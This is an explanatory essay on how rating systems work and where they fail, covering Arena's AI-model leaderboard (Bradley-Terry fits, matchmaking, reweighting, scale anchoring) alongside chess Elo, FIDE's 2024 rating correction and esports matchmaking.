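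If a model changes under the same name, the fit blends the old version with the new one. Suppose a model has 80,000 votes and an update makes it 30 points stronger. After 8,000 more votes, its score will have risen by less than 3 points. The score would need 80,000 votes after the update to get halfway to the new level, while an experienced chess player's rating would get halfway in about 30 games. The model's confidence interval would still be only about 2 points either way, because the fit treats all the votes as evidence about one unchanging model. Ebtekar and Liu warn of the same problem in games. If a rating system assumes that skill is fixed, its uncertainty eventually shrinks so much that new results hardly move the rating.

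Versions of the same model can perform differently. In December 2023, LMSYS listed three dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo separately. The March version had 1106 points and the June version 1112, but the November version did noticeably worse, based on more than 5,000 votes. If all three had shared one entry, its rating would have combined the newest version's weaker results with thousands of votes on the older ones.

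### How Arena handles changes

Arena mainly handles a changed model by treating it as a new entrant. This suits AI models better than gradually discounting old results, as Glicko does, because a model usually changes all at once. The new entrant starts with no votes and a wide interval, but its rating is based only on votes about the current version.

Many models' names include a reasoning setting, and Arena's changelog for October 2026 also lists an Nvidia model labeled NVFP4, a compact number format that makes the model cheaper to run. Readers can see from these labels which configuration received the votes. A user who runs the same model at a lower setting should not expect the same quality.

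For models tested before release, Arena's April 2026 policy requires the developer to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it is retested. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* of 2024 required models served by another company to carry a "third-party" label and keep the same version while listed.

These rules work only if companies are honest about changes or someone notices them. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, an independent project, tries to spot hidden changes by charting each model's score over time. The chart is weak evidence, because votes on other models can lower a model's score, and a real decline may barely show in a score based on tens of thousands of older votes. The project also notes that chatbot apps often add system prompts and filters that are absent from the versions Arena tests,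 so an app can get worse without affecting the leaderboard.

A better check is to collect new votes and score them separately. LMSYS did something similar in 2023, when it gathered 1,000 new votes on the March version of GPT-4 and found that the model was still performing well. A batch of that size has a margin of error of about 21 points, so it could reveal a large decline but not a small one. To detect a 10-point drop, Arena would need at least 4,600 new votes on that model.

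## Who is matched with whom

If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, the choice of opponents would affect how quickly a ranking became accurate, but not the final ranking. Every result would be evidence about the same fixed strengths, so any schedule that linked all the entrants would produce the right order after enough games. Some schedules would need more games than others. A game between players who split their results 90 to 10 provides only about a third as much information as a game between equals. Two players who have never met can be compared only through other players, and the errors in those comparisons add up.

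If the rating model is wrong, the choice of who plays whom can change the ranking, and more games will not correct it. How much this matters depends on how far real results depart from the model and how unevenly games are spread across pairs of entrants.

### Testing the Bradley-Terry model

Tang and colleagues rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight of their datasets. They first split each dataset into two random halves and estimated every player's strength from one half. They then fitted the model to the other half twice, once as usual and once with those estimates as extra inputs. In six of the datasets, including chess, Go and tennis, the extra inputs improved the fit far more than chance could explain.

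This test found nothing on the Arena votes or on Hearthstone, a digital card game. The researchers then tried inputs that allow an entrant to do unusually well or badly against a particular opponent. These improved the fit, and on the Arena votes luck would produce such an improvement only about once in a thousand tries. This result is a little less convincing because it comes from a second test, run after the first found nothing. But a further version used only ratings calculated from earlier votes, which allows for matchmaking that depends on past results, and it rejected the model on Arena much more firmly. It may partly have picked up strengths or voting standards that shifted over time, which would also violate the model's assumptions.

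With about 1.5 million votes, tests like these detect even tiny departures from the rating model. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, measured the size of one kind of departure by using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models to check whether closely related models beat each other as often as their scores imply. Based on results against other models, Llama 3 70B should beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of decisive votes, a gap of 73 points. It won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, a gap of 105 points.

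Across the whole collection, head-to-head votes showed a gap between two versions of the same model about 1.37 times as large as their scores implied. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one model and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. This is probably because two versions of a model give similar answers, so voters decide on the few details that differ, and the better version wins those fairly consistently. Unrelated models differ in many ways, and voters disagree about which differences matter.

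The size of the effect depends on how the fit treats ties, which are more common between related models. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half a win for each side, as Arena does, the factor for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.19. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The correction matters most to a company that wants to know how much better its new model is than its old one.

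Results can also be intransitive, meaning that A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. No single list of scores can represent such a cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tests for milder forms of this in Arena's public set of 57,477 votes, using 15,001 decisive votes between 32 models. It measures how much of the results is inconsistent around loops of models, then does the same for 2,000 sets of votes simulated from a Bradley-Terry model. Fewer than 1% of the simulated sets were as inconsistent as the real votes. Voters can each be consistent and still produce a cycle when their votes are pooled, for example if programmers prefer one model and poets another.

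### Why one number still predicts well

Elo is based on the Bradley-Terry model, yet it predicted results about as well as systems not restricted to that model, and often better. Tang and colleagues explain this by dividing a system's prediction error into two parts. One part would remain even with the best possible settings, because the formula does not match reality. The other arises because the system has to learn those settings as the games come in. A more flexible formula reduces the first part but increases the second.

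Win rates for individual pairs are very hard to learn in tennis because most pairs of players in the data never met. The data contain 190,230 matches between 7,245 players. Elo has to learn one number per player, while a system that tracks the win rate of every pair has to learn about 26 million. That system's log loss was 0.682, hardly better than the 0.693 from always guessing 50%, while Elo's was 0.624.

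Flexible rating systems can predict results better than Elo when there are enough games. In the Hearthstone data, the "players" are 27 types of card deck, with more than 4,600 games each, and some decks counter others. Elo's log loss was 0.6898, barely better than guessing. A system with several numbers per deck reached 0.6847, improving on guessing by about two and a half times as much as Elo did. Flexible systems generally needed about 1,000 games for every player in the pool to overtake Elo.

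Arena has far more data than that, about 23,000 votes per model in this collection, but the flexible systems gained nothing there. Even with settings chosen in hindsight, they fitted the votes hardly better than a Bradley-Terry model did. Scarce data therefore doesn't explain Elo's success on Arena. One number per model captures nearly everything these systems could predict about a vote. This is reassuring for predicting votes, but less so for ordering close models, because a departure from the one-number model that shifts a win rate by one percentage point corresponds to 7 rating points, the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

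### How the schedule changes the order

Tang and colleagues also prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks players sensibly under uniform matching, where every player is equally likely to meet every other. With unlimited games, the fit ranks players by their average score, whether or not the model is true.

In a fitted model, each player's actual points equal the predicted points. Under uniform matching, the predicted average score of a player of strength θ is the mean of 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − θj)) over every player j in the field. This formula is the same for everyone and rises with θ, so a player with a higher average score must also have a higher fitted strength. The same argument holds if some players appear more often than others, as long as the schedule picks the two sides of each game independently.

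The average score gives the true order if the better of any two players does at least as well as the other against every opponent, but this isn't always the case. Suppose A beats B in 60% of games and C in 70%, while B beats C in 90%. A is the favourite against both, but B beats C much more often than A does. The Bradley-Terry model cannot fit all three figures, because if A beats B in 60% of games and B beats C in 90%, the model implies that A beats C in 93%.

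If every pair plays equally often, A's average score is (60 + 70) / 2 = 65%, and B's is (40 + 90) / 2 = 65%, so the fit rates them equally. Playing one pair twice as often as the others changes the ratings as follows, even with millions of games:

| Schedule | Ratings of A and B |
|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | Level |
| Twice as many games between B and C | B ahead by 17 |
| Twice as many games between A and C | B ahead by 16 |
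| Twice as many games between A and B | A ahead by 30 |

Extra games between B and C give more weight to B's best result, which raises B's rating. Extra games between A and C give more weight to A's modest 70% win rate against C, which lowers A's rating. In both cases the fit predicts that B will win about 52% of games against A, although B actually wins 40%.

Uneven matching can do far more damage, even ranking a worse player above a better one. Tang and colleagues constructed an example with five players, numbered from best to worst, in which a better player does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. Only four of the ten possible pairs play. Player 3 plays only player 5, the weakest, and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 loses 99% of games against player 1 and wins 70% against player 4. The remaining games are between players 4 and 5, who are almost equal. The fitted ratings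 put player 3 about 640 points above player 2, even though player 2 would win 60% of games between them. In a simulation of 10,000 games, the two players' confidence intervals were far apart, so the wrong order would have looked certain.

Real pairings are far from uniform. If opponents were picked independently, the correlation between the two sides' ratings would be about zero. The actual correlation was 0.57 in Scrabble, 0.46 in StarCraft, 0.40 in online chess and 0.37 on Arena. Arena's figure probably reflects when models were available as well as how Arena pairs them. Models from the same period tend to be of similar strength, and the weak models of 2023 were mostly matched with each other.

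### Chess players who choose their opponents

Chess players have some control over whom they play because they choose their tournaments. For years, a rule of the international chess federation, FIDE, let the strongest players gain rating points by playing weak opponents. The 400-point rule treated any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400, for which FIDE's table gives the favourite an expected score of 92%. K, the factor that scales rating changes, is 10 for top players, so a win against even a very weak opponent earned 10 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.8 points. A grandmaster who scored 99% against such opponents would gain 0.7 points per game on average, no matter how high the rating already was.

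In September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, won 11 games at small tournaments in Iowa and Louisiana, against players rated as low as 1800, and gained nine rating points. He was trying to complete the 40 games needed to qualify by rating for the Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025), a news report on Chess.com, says that from 1 October FIDE applied the full rating gap, instead of capping it at 400 points, to players rated 2650 or above, about 70 people. A win against someone more than 735 points lower then earned them nothing, because the expected score in FIDE's table is 100%, and a draw lost them five points.

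FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said that at least five other players above 2650 had regularly entered events with many low-rated opponents. He defended the threshold by arguing that players of that standard rarely face weak opposition, whereas grandmasters just below it mostly play in large open tournaments. The grandmaster David Howell replied that the cutoff was arbitrary, that farming had never been a big problem, and that the change would hurt people who make their living from open tournaments. He suggested a narrower rule that would set a minimum average rating for the opponents of anyone trying to qualify for the Candidates.

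*FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*, by TarjeiJS, reports that another grandmaster, Bartlomiej Macieja, pointed out that this was the fourth wording of the rule in four years. Under an earlier wording, in force from 2022 until early 2024, a player could benefit from the rule only once per tournament. Sutovsky acknowledged that FIDE had run no simulations before the latest change and said that none were needed.

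Macieja's strongest objection was that Elo's formula underestimates the weaker player's chances when the rating gap is very large. If a grandmaster scores 99% where FIDE's table says 100%, the grandmaster loses an average of 0.1 points per game, so the new rule lowers the ratings of the same players who gained under the old one. Simulations on past games could have shown how large this loss would be. Both rules let the choice of opponents affect the rating, because both use the wrong expected score for very uneven games.

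FIDE deals with such games differently in rapid and blitz chess, which have shorter time limits. Under a rule in force since December 2024, a game is not rated if the players' ratings differ by 600 points or more and either player is rated above 2600. This avoids the faulty part of the curve but discards results that contain some information. The rule also caused a dispute because FIDE's software did not apply it for most of a year. When FIDE corrected the error, players such as Oleksandr Bortnyk lost points they thought they had won.

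### Can a rating make opponents irrelevant?

A player can gain rating points by choosing opponents even when the curve is accurate, because the player's current rating is often wrong. With K at 20, a player rated 1500 whose true strength is 1700 gains 5.6 points on average from a game against a correctly rated 1600 player, but only about 2 against a 2000 player. Bodwin and Zhang note that under Elo the expected rating change is always largest against an opponent halfway between the player's rating and true strength.

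The same holds for losses when a player is overrated or having a bad day. A player can therefore keep their rating above its proper level, on average, by seeking opponents with similar ratings when in good form and much stronger or weaker ones when in poor form. Some online games make this easy by showing the opponent's rating and letting players leave without a penalty before the game starts.

Bodwin and Zhang asked whether a different formula could make all correctly rated opponents equally attractive. They proved that no such system can cover an unlimited range of skill. For the opponent's rating y to drop out of the expected gain, the expected score of a player rated x has to have the form

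E = 0.5 + β(x) − β(y)

where β is some function that rises with the rating. An expected score cannot exceed 1, so β can differ by at most 0.5 between the best and worst players. Suppose A scores 75% against B, and B scores 75% against C. Each step uses up 0.25, so A must beat C every time, and there is no room for a player D against whom C scores 75%. Chess has far more levels than this. A hobbyist beats a beginner, an expert beats the hobbyist, and a master beats the expert.

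Their workable version requires a player to be indifferent only between reasonably evenly matched opponents. This is possible if K is constant and the expected score has the form above within that range. The simplest case is a straight line, E = 0.5 + a(x − y). A player rated x with true strength x* then gains an average of K × a × (x* − x) rating points per game against any opponent in that range.

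The statistician Jeff Sonas had already proposed a straight-line system for chess in 2002, after finding that it matched the results of strong players as well as Elo's curve did. When Sonas later included weaker players, Elo's curve fitted better, so making ratings independent of the choice of opponents loses some accuracy. The system also might not have stopped top players from gaining points by repeatedly beating weak ones. Sonas's line goes flat beyond a gap of 400 points, like FIDE's old rule, and unless the expected score there is 100%, wins against very weak players still earn points.

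Arena chooses the opponents, as the companies behind most online games do, so a model can't decline a match or look for a weaker opponent. Arena also fits all votes at once, so a score that is temporarily too low doesn't let a model gain extra points.

### Matchmaking in esports

Skill-based matchmaking pairs players with close ratings, so each game is hard to predict and its result provides a lot of information. But nearly everyone wins about half the time, so a player's win rate reveals little about their skill without the opponents' ratings. Beginners and experts are connected only through long chains of players in between. If the curve makes every 100-point step 5 points too wide, the error is small between neighbours but grows to 50 points between players ten steps apart.

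Tang and colleagues simulated this kind of matchmaking with 1,000 players whose strengths changed over time and who faced only opponents ranked within 100 places of them. Elo still predicted results reasonably well, but a more flexible system predicted them much worse than it had when opponents were random and strengths were fixed.

A rating that determines future opponents can also give players a reason to lose. Jiang (2026), in *The Rating You See Is Pricing Tomorrow*, works this out for ranked games such as League of Legends, where promotion brings stronger opponents, longer waits and limits on playing with weaker friends. According to the model, a player tries hard only if

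(increase in the chance of winning) × (value of a win over a loss) ≥ cost of the effort

The value of a win depends partly on how it affects the player's later games. Suppose a win is normally worth 10 units more to a player than a loss, and trying harder raises the chance of winning from 40% to 55% but takes effort equivalent to losing 1 unit. Trying harder then gains the player 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units, which is more than the effort takes away. But if winning leads to a promotion that makes future games 5 units less enjoyable, trying harder gains only 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 units, and the player does better by coasting.

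The rating system cannot tell a strong player who isn't trying from a weaker one who is, so it counts the loss as evidence of lower skill. Jiang suggests making promotion less abrupt, giving higher tiers compensating benefits and showing ratings less precisely. The essay has no data on how often players behave this way, and Jiang concedes that much careless play comes from frustration rather than calculation.

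Engagement-based matchmaking picks opponents to keep people playing. For example, it might give an easier match to someone who has just lost several games. Jiang cites papers from 2017 and 2024 that study such systems, but leaves open whether players are right to suspect particular games of using them.

Matchmaking distorts ratings when the reason for a match also affects its result. Giving someone an easier opponent does not in itself distort them, because the expected score takes the opponent's rating into account. But suppose a strong player is losing because they are tired, so the system gives them a weaker opponent. The weaker player is more likely to win than the ratings imply, and gains a lot of points for a win. Weaker players who often meet tired opponents will therefore end up overrated. More games would not help, because the matchmaking would repeat the same error.

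### How Arena chooses pairs

Arena has two reasons for matching models unevenly. It wants to learn as much as possible from each vote, and it wants visitors to see good answers.

In its 2024 paper on Arena, LMSYS described a rule for the first purpose. It selected each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval. If a pair has n votes and one side wins with probability p, the uncertainty about its win rate is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), and the next vote reduces it by about √(p(1 − p)) / (2n^1.5). A pair with 100 votes is therefore eight times as likely to be selected as a pair with 400 votes and the same win rate. With the same number of votes, an even pair is about 1.7 times as likely to be selected as one that splits 90 to 10. The rule favours new models, which have few votes, and closely matched models, whose results are hard to predict.

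LMSYS tested the rule on votes simulated from real Arena scores. Estimating the win rates of all the pairs to a given precision took 6,800 votes with random pairing and 4,400 with the rule, a saving of about a third. Estimating the Bradley-Terry scores, which the leaderboard publishes, took 17,200 votes with random pairing and 16,400 with the rule, a saving of only about 5%. That is a weak reason to accept uneven matching, which can affect the order of the leaderboard.

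Arena's current policy is closer to equal sampling. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that each public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments to protect the leaderboard's integrity and improve the user experience. The April 2026 version gave more frequent sampling of new and leading public models as an example, but the newer version omits it. In a reply to critics, Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the user experience. This also affects how many votes each developer's models receive.

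Every battle must include at least one public model, so two unreleased models are never matched with each other and can be compared only through their results against public models. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models.

### What reweighting can correct

Arena maintains that its scores stay unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set" because it reweights votes, giving each one less influence if its pair comes up often. In the example with A, B and C, if B and C play twice as many games as the other pairs, each of those games counts half as much, and A and B have equal scores again.

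*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works in general. When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, an unweighted fit can produce different rankings under different sampling rules, even with unlimited votes. Dividing each vote's weight by the probability of selecting its pair lets the fit estimate a fixed set of scores, the ones that would fit best if all pairs met equally often. LMSYS used such weights in 2024, and in July 2025 Arena introduced an improved version that weights battles "inversely proportionally to how frequently they appear".

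The correction makes scores less precise. Suppose one pair has 900 votes and another has 100, and the fit gives both pairs equal influence. The average of their win rates is then only as precise as it would be with 360 votes split evenly, because the 100 votes on the rarer pair get half the weight. Arena reported wider confidence intervals after the change, and therefore more ties. On boards with few votes, scores are already imprecise. Sargent and colleagues mention that in October 2026 the leading model on Arena's mathematics board could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

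The corrected ratings are "unbiased" only in the sense that the weights remove the effect of the schedule. The Bradley-Terry model itself can still be wrong. In the example, the corrected fit rates A and B equally even though A wins 60% of their games. If C and its results were removed, A would lead B by 70 points. Even the corrected ratings therefore depend on which other models are on the list, as in the earlier tests that removed a whole model.

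Weighting votes cannot make up for matchups that never happened. In Tang and colleagues' five-player example, only four pairs meet, all equally often, so weighting by frequency changes nothing and player 3 stays 640 points too high relative to player 2's level. Arena also has pairs that never meet, such as a model it retired last year and one that arrives today.

Giving every model the same total influence would not be enough if some models were still matched mostly with close rivals and others with the whole field. In that case, the weights would also need to balance pairs of models.

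Sargent and colleagues propose adding an AI judge's predictions for answers that no person has voted on, and using the human votes to correct the judge's biases. In their simulations, this cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53%. But they prove that unless the judge is perfect, the site has to keep choosing some pairs at random. A site that matched only new, closely rated or popular models could not make up for the missing comparisons later.

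Arena's policy describes its adjustments but does not list the selection probabilities. Publishing those probabilities would let outsiders check the weights and recalculate the scores for a different schedule, though it would not remove any bias. Anyone can already do some checking by running Arena's public program on its released votes, with and without the weights, to see which models change rank.

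## Rating inflation, deflation and comparison across years

Ratings have no fixed unit of skill. They depend on results against other players in the same pool, and a 200-point lead means an expected score of 76% whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. If all chess players improved by the same amount overnight, no rating would change. A player rated 1800 today may therefore be stronger or weaker than one rated 1800 thirty years ago.

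Inflation means that players of unchanged strength receive higher ratings over time, and deflation means that they receive lower ones. Either can happen even if the system processes every game correctly.

### How points enter and leave a pool

When two players with the same K-factor meet, one gains what the other loses, so the total points in the pool stay the same. The total changes when players join or leave. Suppose a teenager enters at 1200, climbs to 1800 and then gives up chess. The extra 600 points came from opponents, and they leave the pool with the teenager. If those opponents play as well as before, they are now slightly underrated. A player who enters at 1500, drops to 1400 and quits leaves 100 points behind.

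Unequal K-factors also change the total number of rating points. *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, an analysis by the chess coach Vlad Ghita, lists FIDE's K as 40 for new players and most juniors, 20 for most other players and 10 for those rated 2400 or above. If a junior with a K of 40 beats an equally rated adult with a K of 20, the junior gains 20 points and the adult loses 10, so the total rises by 10. If the adult wins, the total falls by 10. Overall, such games add points only if the juniors score better than their ratings predict.

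Ratings alone can't show whether a pool has inflated. ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* reports that only Bobby Fischer and Anatoly Karpov had passed 2700 in the early 1970s, whereas the July 2026 list has 35 players above that level. Inflation could explain the increase, but today's best players may also be better, since they come from a far larger field. FIDE's first list had 555 players, and the latest has around 560,000. An engine analysis of players' moves in ChessBase's *The Elo ratings* points to deflation, since it found that players in 2019 were stronger than equally rated players in 2000.

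### Underrated newcomers in chess

In 2023, FIDE asked the statistician Jeff Sonas to check its rating system. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024), he compared five years of results with FIDE's table of expected scores. Players rated 200 points above their opponents were expected to score 76% but scored only 68%, the expected score for a lead of about 130 points. With K at 20, a favourite who plays ten such games loses about 16 rating points on average.

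The same pattern appeared at almost every level. Players rated 1000 were expected to score 8% against players rated 1400, but scored 19%. Players rated 2000 did worse than expected against the same opponents. Judged by their results, the 1000 and 2000 groups were less than 600 points apart instead of 1000. Players rated around 1600 did worse than expected against weaker opponents and better than expected against stronger ones. Sonas concluded that the ratings were too spread out, and that no particular group was overrated.

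Luck explains only a little of this. Some players have high ratings partly because of recent luck, so favourites should fall slightly short. But with K at 20, luck moves a rating by about 40 points, which is small compared with the differences between players across a 1000-point range. The shortfall also grew over time, which luck would not cause. *should these quantities be linear* (2023), a commentary on Sonas's earlier data, notes that between 2008 and 2012 every shortfall of more than 3 percentage points involved at least one player rated under 2000. In games from 2021 to 2023, some shortfalls reached 15 percentage points.

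Sonas blamed the formula that sets a player's first rating. It relied on a handful of results, so it set ratings too low for players who started badly and too high for those who started well. Between 2010 and 2013, newcomers with first ratings between 1100 and 1199 gained an average of 22 points in their first 15 rated games, while those who entered above 2000 lost points. The two errors roughly cancelled out, because 46% of new ratings were between 1600 and 1899 and the rest fell on both sides of that range.

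That balance disappeared as FIDE lowered its minimum rating and many children took up tournament chess. From 2015 on, the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, the range in which newcomers were most underrated. Sonas distinguishes this underrating from improvement, because a newcomer who is already better than their first rating takes points from opponents without getting any stronger. Those opponents then become slightly underrated and take points from the next people they play, so the loss spreads upwards through the pool.

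The number of masters fits this account. FIDE's list grew enormously after 2010, but the number of players rated 2200 or higher was between 20,000 and 21,000 every January, and it fell in each of the five years to 2024. Sonas found it hard to believe that almost none of the new juniors had reached master strength. The very best players were the last to lose points because they mostly play each other.

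Some people in chess expected the ratings to correct themselves, since an underrated player who keeps playing eventually reaches the right level. Sonas replied that the correction cannot catch up while new underrated players keep arriving. As newcomers rise to the right level, they also take points from players whose ratings were correct.

### The correction of March 2024

On 1 March 2024, FIDE moved every player rated between 1000 and 2000 closer to 2000:

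new rating = old rating + 0.4 × (2000 − old rating)

A rating of 1000 became 1400, 1500 became 1700 and 1950 became 1970. The correction preserved the players' order but reduced every gap between players rated below 2000 by 40%, in line with Sonas's finding that real differences in strength were about 60% as large as the ratings implied. Players rated 1300 and 1500, for example, moved to 1580 and 1700. The stronger player's expected score fell from 76% to 67%, close to the 68% that such favourites had been scoring.

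FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) lists three other changes. FIDE raised the minimum rating from 1000 to 1400, restored the 400-point rule for every game and changed the calculation of first ratings. A newcomer's results now include two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800, which pull extreme first ratings towards the middle. More than a decade earlier, Sonas had suggested a similar rule with opponents rated 1600, but FIDE's rating commission considered that number arbitrary.

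Sonas tested the plan by replaying the games of 2022 and 2023 as if FIDE had made the changes in January 2022. The full correction removed about two-thirds of the favourites' shortfall, and a version half as large removed about one-third. The rest remained mainly because the correction didn't change ratings above 2000. In simulations that kept the minimum rating at 1000, deflation soon came back.

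In *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*, TarjeiJS reports the objections of Otto Milvang, an international arbiter and member of FIDE's technical commission. Milvang agreed that the correction would undo past deflation, but argued that it would not stop new deflation, because talented juniors would still climb at the expense of established players. He also opposed the higher minimum. A player who performs below 1400 gets no rating, so many players just above that line were lucky to cross it. Milvang proposed removing the minimum and changing the rating formula.

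Milvang also raised an objection about national pools. The average rating was 1803 in Germany and 1298 in India, and he said nobody could tell how much of this difference was real. The correction shrinks such a gap by about 40% whether it is real or not. Only games between German and Indian players could show how large the gap should be.

Sonas also acknowledged a weakness. Juniors often play each other, and if two of them improve equally and then draw, neither gains points, so they remain underrated until they play adults. Chess Scotland's system awards points to both juniors after such a draw, but Sonas left this out to keep ratings easy to calculate.

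### What happened after the correction

In *FIDE rating changes*, vladchess found only mild deflation in the first seven months. The average rating rose by 2 points among players under 19, and fell by 3 among those aged 20 to 38 and by 7 among older players. But the imaginary draws had not produced higher first ratings. Players who joined between March and October 2024 averaged 1571. Those who joined in a similar period of 2023 had averaged 1331, which the correction formula converts to 1599. The two groups may have differed in strength, so this comparison does not prove that the new rule failed.

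From the reform to June 2025, the average rating of all players fell by about one point a month. Ghita treats this as continuing deflation, but the average can also fall because weaker players join. About 3,500 people were joining each month. If they entered 100 points below the average, they would lower the average of half a million players by 0.7 points a month without anyone being underrated. The histogram for June 2025 gives some support to Milvang, since it shows a cluster of players at the new minimum of 1400.

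Data up to December 2025 give a better test because they follow age groups over time. Ghita, in *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, found that under-18s were gaining points more slowly than before the reform, as expected if their first ratings were now closer to their real strength. But they were still gaining, and players over 50 were losing the most. Ghita gives the example of a 1900 player who draws with a junior rated 1500. The 1900 player loses 8.4 points, even if the junior really plays at 1900 level and a draw is a fair result.

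More than 80% of rated games in 2025 were between players from the same country, so relatively few games link the national pools. Using nearly 200,000 international games, Ghita found large national differences. Vietnamese players were estimated to perform 101 points above their ratings and Chinese players 100 above, while Swiss and Austrian players perform 64 below. A typical Vietnamese player rated 1900 should therefore score about 72% against a typical Austrian with the same rating. These estimates rely on players who travel to tournaments, who may not be typical of their countries.

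FIDE may soon again change how points enter the pool. *Keep online, FIDE chess ratings separate* (News Arena, August 2026) reported on plans to convert a newcomer's online rating into a first FIDE rating. That first rating would be based on a much longer record of games instead of a handful of tournament results, but grandmaster Arjun Erigaisi objected that honest play is harder to ensure online.

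Online games adjust whole rating scales more readily than chess does. League of Legends has started ranked seasons with what players call a soft reset, which moves everyone part of the way towards the middle, much as FIDE did for players below 2000. If a game halves each player's distance from 1500, a player at 2100 drops to 1800 and one at 900 rises to 1200. If the old ratings were accurate, the reset makes them less accurate for a while. Two players who were 200 points apart are now 100 apart, so the stronger one is expected to score 64% but still scores 76%, and gains points until the gap is 200 again. A rank from the first week of a season is therefore not comparable with one from the end of the previous season.

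### How Arena anchors its scale

Models on Arena don't take points from each other, because Arena fits all the scores at once. But a Bradley-Terry fit determines only the differences between scores, so Arena has to choose a zero point. Arena describes multiplying the fitted strengths by 400 and adding 1000 as a "purely cosmetic transformation". In its tables, Arena has also used Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model that joined in December 2023, as an anchor at exactly 1114 points. The tables give that score a margin of error of zero because Arena set it instead of estimating it.

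Mixtral has the same score, 1114, in Arena's tables for separate categories of prompts. If another model scores higher in one category than in the next, its lead over Mixtral is larger there, but it is not necessarily better at the first kind of task than at the second.

A frozen model is a good anchor because its ability cannot change. But an anchor only sets the zero point of the scale and cannot correct the distances between models. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1527 points, 413 more than Mixtral, which implies an expected score of about 92% against it. Few if any voters have compared the two directly, so this estimate relies on a chain of comparisons through models released between them, and small errors at each step add up. Chess has the same problem when comparing ratings between countries whose players rarely meet.

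In its first months, Arena used Elo updates, and its scores shifted as stronger models arrived. LMSYS announced the first table on 3 May 2023, with Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, in the lead at 1169 points. A week later, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) added GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Vicuna-13B fell to 1083. Another open model, Koala-13B, fell from 1022 points in that update to 992 six weeks later in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), although its weights had not changed. The new models were much stronger than their starting rating, so they took points from older ones, as underrated juniors do in chess. The second table was based on only 13,000 votes, so some of the movement was probably chance.

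Arena has since changed its method several times. The main changes come from LMSYS's posts and, from July 2025, from Arena's changelog.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Bradley-Terry fit replaces Elo | GPT-3.5 Turbo's March version at 1106, compared with 1155 in May |
| August 2024 | Style control, as a separate ranking | A second set of scores for the same models |
| July 2025 | Limit on repeated prompts | About 10% of votes removed |
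| July 2025 | New weights for battles | Wider intervals and more ties |
| January 2026 | Filters applied more consistently | Few changes in rank, larger changes for models with few votes |
| May 2026 | Votes from converted chat sessions added | Slight shifts in scores |

Style control, the correction for length and formatting, matters especially when comparing scores over time. LMSYS (2024) introduced it as an option alongside the ordinary ranking. By August 2025 it was normal enough that Arena announced its search leaderboard would be an exception. Scores with and without style control are calculated differently, so a difference between an old score and a new one may come from the correction.

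Comparing top scores from different dates can be misleading. A copy of Arena's text ranking from 25 June 2025, in Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), has a Google model in first place with 1477 points. In October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led LMArena's overview page with 1451. The best available model had not become worse between those dates. There were several changes in July and September, and the published scores aren't enough to determine how much each one contributed.

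In July 2026, Arena also recalculated the scores of a single model, Claude Fable 5, on four of its boards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

### Comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 model

GPT-4's 1274 points in May 2023 cannot be meaningfully compared with Carbon's 1527, because the two scores come from different fits with different zero points, rules and opponents. The 253-point difference therefore does not mean that Carbon has an expected score of 81% against GPT-4. Scores published in 2024 and 2026 cannot be compared this way either.

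Two scores from the same table are comparable, even if one of the models is old. Arena makes this easier by keeping votes on retired models in its calculations. But the comparison relies on chains of intermediate models, and most votes on the older model were cast earlier, when people may have voted differently.

Even the size of a rating point can change, because it depends on how often votes produce a winner. Suppose one model wins 70% of decisive votes against another, and 36% of all votes between them are ties or "both are bad". If each of these counts as half a win, the stronger model's average score is 63%, which gives a gap of 91 points. If voters always have to choose a winner, its score is 70% and the gap is 147 points, although their preferences are the same.

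In May 2026, Arena added votes from converted chat sessions, none of which are ties. Combining them with the older votes should widen the rating gaps between models, unless people who would otherwise have voted for a tie skip the choice or choose at random. Conversely, a larger share of draws in chess would bring the ratings of strong and weak players closer together.

### Voters become harder to please

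The share of votes that produce a winner has changed even for models that stayed the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether voters had become harsher, using Arena's public record from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only the 1,260,967 votes between frozen models and excluded 23 model names that could refer to a changing model.

Comparing all votes from 2023 with all votes from 2024 would mix up voters' standards with the quality of the models. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each pair of models with itself at different times:

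chance of a "both are bad" vote = the pair's own baseline + β × months since May 2023

Here β is the average monthly change within a pair, which was 1.71 percentage points. Overall, an average of 17.1% of votes were "both are bad". When the regression used only votes from 2024, β was 1.91 points. Most of the 2,231 pairs in the regression met for only a few months, so the researchers also looked at the fourteen pairs that voters had judged at least 50 times in both mid-to-late 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

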